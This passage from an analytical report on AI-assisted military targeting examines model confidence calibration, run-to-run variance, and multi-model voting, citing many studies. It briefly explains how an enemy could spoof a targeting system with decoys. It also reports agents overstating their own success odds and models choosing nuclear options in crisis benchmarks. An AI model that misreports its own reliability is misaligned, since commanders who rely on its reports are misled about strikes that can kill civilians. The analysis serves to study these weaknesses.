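Defense One comments that the result is also a reminder of how vulnerable AI can be to data spoofing, in which an enemy deliberately feeds a system false data. Spoofing is worse than a shift caused by snow because the enemy chooses it to do damage. Suppose the enemy in the district of 20,000 buildings learns that antennas and parked trucks produce high scores, and places them outside 200 ordinary houses. If each house now scores 0.87, the number of buildings with that score rises from 334 to 534, and the share of command posts among them falls from 26 to 16 per cent. The enemy can also remove the antennas from its real command posts, which lowers the share further. Recalibrating on data that includes the decoys helps only until the enemy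 changes them.

### Language models' stated confidence

The scores in the Air Force test came from an object-recognition program. When an agent writes that it is 87 per cent confident, that figure is part of the text it generates, and researchers have to compare it with outcomes in the same way. Some systems instead use the share of repeated runs, or of agents, that give the same answer. Researchers have to check those shares against outcomes too before anyone can read them as probabilities.

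*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that included science, logic and reading comprehension, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. Most models were underconfident on the easier sets of questions and overconfident on hard ones. One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the models' average stated confidence was 34 per cent, but the real chance of being right was under 10 per cent.

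People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues explain that it can arise without any motive to boast, because confidence is only loosely related to difficulty. The pattern is likely to matter in targeting, because the buildings that most need an assessment are the ones an enemy has tried to disguise.

The models in that study were mostly from 2024 and 2025. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from early 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25 per cent confidence every time would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer model, was last with 0.367. Because the Brier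 score also rewards resolution, a good score alone does not prove good calibration. The results do show that the choice of model matters a great deal and that a newer model is not always the safer choice.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy has been larger on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. They removed 13, mostly because the problems already had solutions or had faulty wording. On the remaining 87, the model's stated chance of success averaged 62 per cent, but it resolved nine, or 10 per cent. The expected calibration error was 0.51. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 per cent every time.

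Yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70. Its stated chances were a fair guide to which problems to try first, though a very poor guide to how likely it was to succeed. It resolved three of the eight problems it scored from 0.80 to 0.89, the band that would include the example building's score. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and a model that picks its own problems may pick those it has misjudged. Still, an organisation could use such scores to sort a queue long before it could rely on them as probabilities.

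Agents add a further difficulty because they take many steps before reaching a result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should estimate whether the whole task will succeed, since several different next steps may be acceptable and only the outcome can be clearly labelled as success or failure. For an agent that searches intelligence databases, that outcome would be whether its final assessment of the building was right. In the paper's experiments, the software records 0.5 if an agent leaves out its confidence or writes it in the wrong format. That is reasonable in an experiment, but on a commander's screen it would look as if the agent had judged the odds to be even.

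Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Telling the model to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. The wording of a question can therefore change the confidence score for the same work.

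Another way to test a model is to see whether it declines to answer when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. On the late-2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates were 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at particular settings. In November, the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

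The difference is large in practice. Two models might each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, leaving aside partial answers. The model with a rate of 4 per cent would give about one wrong answer and decline the other 29 questions, so 98 per cent of its answers would be right. The model with a rate of 59 per cent would give about 18 wrong answers, so only 80 per cent of its answers would be right. A staff officer who sees only the answers cannot tell which model produced them.

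A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 per cent, and a model could reach zero by declining every question. The rate also cannot show calibration, because it does not use stated probabilities. The benchmark covers subjects such as law, health and software, where the correct answers are on record.

### Who knows what the building was

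Calibrating a targeting system requires both the score it gave each building and the truth about that building, which someone has to establish during a war. Different parties usually hold these two pieces of information. The armed force has the scores and the strike records. The enemy knows where its command posts were. Residents and the organisations that interview them know who lived in a house, but they see neither the scores nor the target list. The software company may have only what its customer chooses to return.

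After a strike, the armed force tries to fill the gap by assessing the damage, mostly from the air. Just Security, discussing the conflicting accounts of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, describes this process as neither quick nor conclusive. The assessment can often show that a building has collapsed. It is harder to tell whether the building contained a headquarters, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence.

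The best data on such errors concern civilian deaths. They can't be used to tell whether a building was a command post, since a real one can have families inside, but they show how much an aerial view can miss. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment by the research organisations RAND and CNA, cites a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground found civilian casualties, the assessment from aerial video had missed them. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) compares totals for the US-led campaign in Iraq and Syria in 2019. The monitoring group Airwars estimated 465 to 1,113 civilian deaths, and the Pentagon reported 22. Airwars made its estimate from a distance, but RAND reviewed both sets of procedures and found serious flaws in the Pentagon's.

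The errors also vary with where the casualties are. According to the RAND and CNA assessment, military sources are good at detecting casualties in the open or in vehicles but worse when an air strike hits a building, because video cannot show what is under a collapsed roof. Labels for strikes on buildings, such as the one in the example, are therefore likely to be among the least reliable. The strike records also have gaps, and one US operator told the researchers that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much".

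Biased assessment can make a miscalibrated score look calibrated. Suppose an armed force strikes 100 buildings scored 0.87, of which only 48 were command posts. If assessors recognise one in four of the 52 mistakes, they record 13 errors and count the other 87 strikes as correct. The records then show 87% accuracy, which matches the score, when the true figure is 48%. Recalibrating on these records would leave the score unchanged. The bias grows if the assessors know the score and use it to decide doubtful cases, because the records then depend partly on the score they are used to check.

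Some cases have no clear answer even for someone who can inspect the building in person. A house where one officer keeps a radio might or might not count as a command post. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats such ambiguous labels as a separate source of calibration error. Military records tend to omit the ambiguity because they reduce a judgement to a yes or no. The Pentagon, for instance, accepts a report of civilian casualties as credible if it is "more likely than not" true, so a report judged 55 per cent likely to be true gets the same entry as one judged 99 per cent likely.

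The United States has recently reduced its capacity to collect these facts. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*, report that the Pentagon may partly restore the programme. An AI assistant could sort reports faster, but it cannot replace a visit to the site. If it relies on the same images as the targeting system, it may also repeat that system's mistakes.

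An armed force could get better labels by having assessors who have not seen the scores check a random sample of buildings at every score, including buildings it decided not to strike. This is easy in an exercise, because the force knows where it put its mock headquarters. In a war, it usually has to wait until its troops control the ground and can search buildings and read captured documents. By then the enemy has moved elsewhere, and the force has learned only how the enemy hid its command posts in the place it left.

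## Variation between repeated runs of one model

An armed force can take months to establish what a building was, and may never find out. Rerunning the model is a tempting substitute for checking its output against the facts, because ten more runs take seconds and require no knowledge of the building. In the example, the model recommended the building in nine of ten runs on the same data.

Output variance is how much one model's answer changes when someone repeats a question or alters it slightly. The change can come from randomness in the model's word selection, from different wording of the question, or from small differences in the input that should not matter.

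### Why the answers change

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by T before it applies the softmax function, so a lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores. If three possible next words had the same raw scores as the truck and bus labels (3, 1 and −1), the software would pick the top word 87 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5 and 67 per cent at 2. At zero it always picks the top word. An engineer can therefore make a model's answers look more settled by lowering the temperature, without giving the model more evidence.

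Even a temperature of zero does not remove all variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI systems that build websites, 113 of 980 programming tasks (11.5 per cent) changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature zero. One known cause is rounding in computer arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely words a model produces. Sethi compared six methods of checking a model's answers on a set of maths problems and traced their entire apparent benefit to one problem, which the model answered differently when it received the identical request again.

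In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the effects of changes in wording and format separately from variation between identical runs. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", or fail because a database returns its columns in a new order. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

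The order of the options in a question can also change a model's answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the four options in 48 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer under every ordering for 35 per cent of the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 did so for 56 per cent. A staff officer may therefore influence the result by listing "command post" before "clinic" in a question.

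When an agent works in many steps, a small early difference can grow. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain in which language models place the orders. For one model, a measure of how strongly the chain magnified swings in demand was 8.0 in one run and 134.2 in a rerun with identical prompts and settings. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect the same in military planning. In their example, two staffs give the same problem to the same system and receive different options, although neither has made a mistake.

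### Counting the answers

The usual measure of how far repeated runs agree is self-consistency:

C = number of runs that give the most common answer / total number of runs

For the example building, C is 9/10, or 0.9. With only two possible answers, C cannot fall below 0.5, and ten tosses of a fair coin give an average C of about 0.62.

Counting is easy when the model answers yes or no. When it writes sentences, someone has to decide which ones count as the same answer. "The building is a command post" and "the enemy commands its troops from this building" share few words but mean much the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together if each implies the other, and they use a language model or a similar program to judge that. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the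 groups:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs in each group. H is 0 if all the runs agree, 0.33 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that also treated differences in wording as uncertainty.

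The grouping can hide or create disagreement. Their program once put an exact date and the bare year in different groups, although the difference probably did not matter. In targeting, it would be worse to group answers together when the difference does matter. The strict rule separates "a command post with families upstairs" from "a command post" because the first implies the second but the second does not imply the first. A looser rule that looked only for the words "command post" would merge them, and the count would no longer show that any answer mentioned families.

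### Repeated runs in military scenarios

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the American president should do. They collected 20 free-form answers in each simulation and compared every pair, using a score from about 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In trials on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more to indicate a real difference. No pair of answers to the crisis counted as consistent. One GPT-4 answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while another advised spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising crews to use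 non-lethal force.

According to the paper's abstract, rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. The detailed results only partly support this. With the temperature at zero, 20 prompts with the same meaning produced about as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than sampling at 1, the usual default. When the researchers also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision, the variation for most models matched that from sampling at 0.6 to 0.8. Some of that variation may well be justified, because different crises can call for different advice.

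Chupilkin (2025) used simpler questions and many more runs in *The Prompt War*. He wrote 640 versions of a decision on whether to invade another country and ran each 100 times on GPT-4o mini, which answered with a score from 0 to 100. High odds of victory raised the average score by 23 points, and strong domestic support raised it by 26. Both also raised the standard deviation between runs of the same version (roughly, the typical distance from the average) by about two points, so the answers were less repeatable when the model came closest to recommending war. This may be partly arithmetic, because scores near the bottom of the scale have less room to vary. The effect also did not appear in a scenario about defending a partner country.

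The models in both studies are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times. In the prompts about escalating a crisis, it had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of these prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers reshuffled the options before every run, so these figures reflect both chance and sensitivity to the order of the options.

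The models differed greatly in how consistently they answered. All five runs agreed on 72 per cent of the escalation prompts for Gemini but on 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from prompts where other runs had chosen something else, so a user who saw a nuclear threat in one run could easily have seen something milder in the next. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also chose the actual use of nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues conclude that stable answers "are not inherently safe".

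Experts disagree about what a government should do in a crisis, so these experiments have no correct answers to score against. They can show that answers vary, but not whether more consistent answers are better.

### How often consistent answers are wrong

The main part of Ding's study used exam questions, which have an answer key. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computing course put questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question, and collected 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Some were graduate-level science questions with four options. The rest came from a mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each question, Ding checked whether the majority answer was right and compared the result with C.

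The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the questions with higher C are always the ones the model gets right, as far as ties allow, and 0 if there is no relation. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Consistent answers were therefore right more often than inconsistent ones every time, but the link was weak, especially on the science questions:

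| Model, on the science questions | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Questions with C of 0.8 or more | Majority answer wrong, on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same comparison | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |

When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time, only slightly below the model's 52 per cent error rate over all the questions. Many of these errors also recurred across users. On 28 per cent of the science questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer, although they had written their own prompts.

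The 48 per cent figure is not an estimate for any targeting system. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not one of the models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody recorded the exact model versions the participants used, but a smaller rerun with a recorded version again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini model and no more accurate. A few questions may have faulty answer keys. Above all, the questions contain no satellite images or conflicting reports, and no enemy is trying to mislead the model.

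Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In a small check, Ding ran 48 science questions ten times each and found that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a C of 0.8 on 88 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 36 per cent of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was 20 per cent.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by using models that can switch it on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, for example, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model. With reasoning on, the models were also wrong less often, and C still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.94). This is much better than Ding's result, so how useful C is depends heavily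 on the model and the test.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 extra runs. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many fully consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, repeated runs will be unable to expose a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. It had worked well on inconsistent errors, but did about as well as guessing on the consistent ones.

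The more consistent of two models is not necessarily the safer one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes.

### From "the same every time" to "probably right"

Many people would find it natural to reason about a repeated recommendation like this:

1. The model gives the same answer on nearly every run.
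2. If it does so, the model is sure of the answer.
3. If the model is sure of an answer, the answer is probably right.
4. Therefore the answer is probably right.

Anyone can check the first premise by running the model again. The second is acceptable if "sure" means only that the model gives this answer a high probability at the current settings. Even then, the result depends on the temperature, and at zero almost any answer will look sure.

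The argument fails at its third premise, which holds only if past answers with the same C, on similar cases, usually proved right. Confidence scores have to pass the same calibration test. Repeated runs cannot provide that track record because they all use the same model and data, so a mistaken association learned in training, or an image that is seven years out of date, affects every run. A model that received only the old record of the school at Minab could have classified it as a military site in all of a thousand runs.

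Running a model more times gives a more precise estimate of how often it would recommend a building, but does not show whether the building is a command post. If the model recommends the building in nine of ten runs, the share over an unlimited number of runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. With 900 of 1,000 runs, the range narrows to 88 to 92 per cent.

Wide disagreement between runs is a warning, and it is more informative than close agreement, which is only weak reassurance. If ten runs split five to five on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. If they split nine to one, either one run is wrong or nine are, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

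By a rough calculation from Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 on the science questions, a C of 0.8 or more multiplies the odds that the majority answer is right by about 1.2, and a lower C multiplies them by about 0.6. If the answer started with a 50 per cent chance of being right, high agreement would raise that to 54 per cent and low agreement would cut it to 36. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the results would be 65 and 31 per cent. High agreement is stronger evidence with that model, but low agreement still changes the estimate more.

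Disagreement between runs is a reason to check an answer again, but it does not show that the majority answer is wrong. Runs can differ because several courses of action are reasonable, as in the crisis scenarios, or because a program has grouped the answers badly.

Repetition is also more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. In one of Sethi's tests with a small model, agreement between the answers to reworded prompts ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But letting the software replace the doubtful answers changed none of the results and took more than four times as many requests to the model.

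### Nine runs in ten

Nine runs favoured the example building, so the recommendation is probably not a fluke that would disappear on the next run. If the runs had split five to five, the staff would have had good reason to set the model's answer aside until they knew why. How much further the nine runs should raise the commander's confidence depends on how often this system's consistent recommendations have proved right in similar cases.

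The commander would also need to know the temperature and whether the ten prompts were identical. Nine matching answers at a temperature of 1 are slightly better evidence than nine at 0.1, where nearly all runs tend to match anyway. Nine matching answers to differently worded questions would be better still, because they would show that the result does not depend on one phrase. The staff could also ask the model whether the building is in civilian use. If it said yes as readily as it recommended the building, the ten runs would have measured little more than a tendency to agree with the question.

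All ten runs used the same data. If those data omit the newer report about the families, another hundred runs will not take it into account. A more useful test is to add the report and run the model ten more times. If the count fell from nine to three, the staff would know that the recommendation depends heavily on whether the report is true, and they could send a drone to check.

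## Agreement among several models

Rerunning one model cannot expose a mistake it makes every time, but asking other models might, because they may not share the mistake. In the example, five agents have assessed the building and four support the recommendation, a vote share of 80 per cent.

A vote share looks like a confidence score, but it only measures how many agents gave the same output. A staff officer can count the votes without knowing whether any building the agents ever assessed was a command post. A calibrated confidence score indicates how often such outputs prove right, which can only be established from a record of outcomes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls calibration a "population-level property", so a single vote of four to one cannot be calibrated. A long series of such votes is calibrated only if the majority proves right in 80 of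 every 100.

### Condorcet's argument

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published an argument for treating agreement as evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of jury theorems. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time in a group of three, 94.2 per cent in a group of five and 98 per cent in a group of nine.

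The theorem requires voters to do better than chance, a condition called competence. When voters do worse than chance, a majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time. Models that are competent on average can still do worse than chance on one kind of building. An enemy that disguises its headquarters or builds decoys is trying to create cases where most models are wrong.

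Voters are independent if, given the truth about a building, learning that one voter was wrong does not change the chance that another was. Five agents running on one model are not independent, because they all rely on the associations that model learned from its training data. Giving one agent the role of "imagery analyst" and another the role of "sceptic" does not replace those associations.

Five different models do not make independent judgements if they all read the same satellite image. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence would not mislead an ideal juror. If one image in ten shows a decoy good enough to fool any careful reader, a majority vote of a thousand excellent models will be right about 90 per cent of the time.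 Higher accuracy requires another source, such as an intercepted call or a visit by an informant.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension. Across all buildings, for example, the models' errors are correlated because many of them misclassify the same decoys. Among decoys alone, the errors may well be independent, but the models are no longer competent.

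### Five voters worked through

Suppose five agents each give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the building is a command post. Before they vote, the chance that it is one is 50 per cent. A "yes" from one agent is then 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, times as likely if the building is a command post as if it is not, and a "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the agents err independently, the ratios multiply:

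- five votes to none: 4⁵ = 1,024, which is a probability of 1,024 / 1,025, or 99.9 per cent
- four votes to one: 4⁴ × 1/4 = 64, which is a probability of 64 / 65, or 98.5 per cent

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) represents correlated errors with the beta-binomial model, in which agents tend to err together because some cases are harder than others. Each building has its own probability q that any given agent will judge it correctly, and for a given q the agents err independently. The values of q follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The agents' average accuracy is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two agents' errors is 1 / (a + b + 1).

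For an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4, a + b = 1 / 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, so a = 1.2 and b = 0.3. Most buildings then have a q close to 1, but about 15 per cent have a q below one half, so each agent is more likely to be wrong than right on those buildings.

The first agent is right with a probability of 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.80. If it is right, the building is probably an easy one, so the second agent's chance rises to 2.2 / 2.5, or 0.88, and the chance keeps rising with each further success. Multiplying the five chances gives

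P(all five right) = (1.2 × 2.2 × 3.2 × 4.2 × 5.2) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5 × 4.5 × 5.5) = 0.568

P(all five wrong) = (0.3 × 1.3 × 2.3 × 3.3 × 4.3) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5 × 4.5 × 5.5) = 0.039

A unanimous vote is therefore right with a probability of 0.568 / (0.568 + 0.039), or about 93.5 per cent. For a vote of four to one, any of the five agents could be the odd one out:

P(four right, one wrong) = 5 × (1.2 × 2.2 × 3.2 × 4.2 × 0.3) / 324.84 = 0.164

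P(four wrong, one right) = 5 × (1.2 × 0.3 × 1.3 × 2.3 × 3.3) / 324.84 = 0.055

where 324.84 is the same product of 1.5 to 5.5 as before. The majority of four is right with a probability of 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.055), or about 75 per cent. The same calculation for other votes and another correlation gives:

| Error correlation | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 80% |
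| 0.4 | 93.5% | 75% | 58% |
| 0.68 | 87% | 61% | 53% |

At a correlation of 0.4, a unanimous panel of five is slightly weaker evidence than two independent agents who agree (94.1 per cent). A vote of four to one is weaker evidence than a single agent's answer (80 per cent). Correlation also makes unanimity more common as well as less informative. Five independent agents would all agree on 33 per cent of buildings, while the correlated agents all agree on 61 per cent.

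These figures are based on even odds that a building is a command post. If only one building in ten is, the 93.5 per cent falls to 62 per cent and the 75 per cent falls to 25 per cent.

For the example building, the answer also depends on what the fifth agent's objection means. If it means "not a command post" and the five agents were independent, the vote would raise the probability that the building is a command post from 50 to 98.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.4, the probability would rise only to 75 per cent. But the four agents in the majority all rely on one image, and if they also run on one model, they may always vote together. Their four votes would then count as one, an equally accurate fifth agent would cancel it, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The statement "four of five agents agree" is compatible with all three probabilities.

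### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a shorthand for this loss of information. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of one vote σ². The average of k independent votes has a variance of σ²/k. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance is σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k, which is larger. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

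effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five agents with a correlation (r) of 0.4 count as about 1.9 independent votes (5 / 2.6). Unless r falls, the total stays below 1/r, or 2.5 votes, however many agents are added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

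All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Independent voters of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98 per cent. Across all items, the majority answer was right on 72.0 per cent and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8 per cent. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried more complex ways of combining the votes, some of which used the correct answers. The reliable ones recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

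The test may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most and counted a model as wrong when it sided with a sizeable human minority. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature barely altered the result, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. By a rough estimate, panels of ten human annotators were worth four to six votes.

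Buying models from several suppliers also does little to restore independence. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

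Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a much larger group of more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

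If that pattern continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that other good models also make. The Pentagon's plan to stop depending on a single model therefore protects it more against losing a supplier than against mistakes that several models share.

Lower correlation may also matter less than higher accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge statements as true or false and measured how often both accepted the same false one. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, that rate is

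p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept a given false statement 10.4 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 lowers this to 8.8 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.4 but halving each model's error rate to 10 per cent lowers it to 4.6 per cent.

In the experiments on 15 models, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Those figures come from one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With a second method, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, so the benefit of mixing families was small at best.

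Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. An operator puts a statement and its opposite to two models separately. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the same false statement and reject its opposite.

### When every model is wrong

A correlation describes two models at a time, but a commander who sees a unanimous panel needs to know how often all of its members are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this the co-failure rate and proves that the correlations between pairs cannot reveal it. Three models, X, Y and Z, and four equally common kinds of building are enough to show why:

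| Kind of building | Panel A: models that are wrong | Panel B: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the buildings, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. A quarter is the product of the two models' error rates, so the errors of any two models in a panel are uncorrelated. The models in panel A are never all wrong on the same building, while those in panel B are all wrong on a quarter of the buildings. On a yes-or-no question, unanimous answers are always right in panel A and always wrong in panel B.

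The 93.5 and 75 per cent for five agents depend on the beta-binomial model as well as on the correlation of 0.4. Chen considers a different cause of correlation, in which some cases mislead every agent and errors on all the others are independent. Suppose 9.1 per cent of buildings mislead all five agents, and each agent errs independently on 12 per cent of the rest. Average accuracy is again 80 per cent and the correlation is again 0.4. But a unanimous vote is right only 84 per cent of the time, while a vote of four to one is right 99.7 per cent of the time, because the dissenting vote shows that the building is not one that misleads all five. Real panels probably fall somewhere between the two statistical models, and only tests on real cases can show where.

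Chen measured the co-failure rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But the gap between the predicted and observed rates grew steadily as Chen added models, and the prediction was also too low on a harder set of maths problems and on programming tasks.

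The co-failure rate, β, limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by guessing which model to trust. Such a method can be right at most 1 − β of the time, because in the remaining cases no model gives the correct answer. On the maths problems the limit was 94.8 per cent and the best single model scored 83.6 per cent, which left room for improvement. Simple voting often failed to improve on the best model, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Across every possible group of three from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, majority voting scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points below on a harder one.

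The form of the question also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen put 79 science questions to the same models twice, first with four options and then with the options removed. Every model failed on 10 of the open questions (12.7 per cent), but there were no such failures in the multiple-choice version. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large pool will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. A low co-failure rate on multiple-choice tests is therefore little reassurance about an agent that has to identify a building without being given options.

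### The case for trusting agreement

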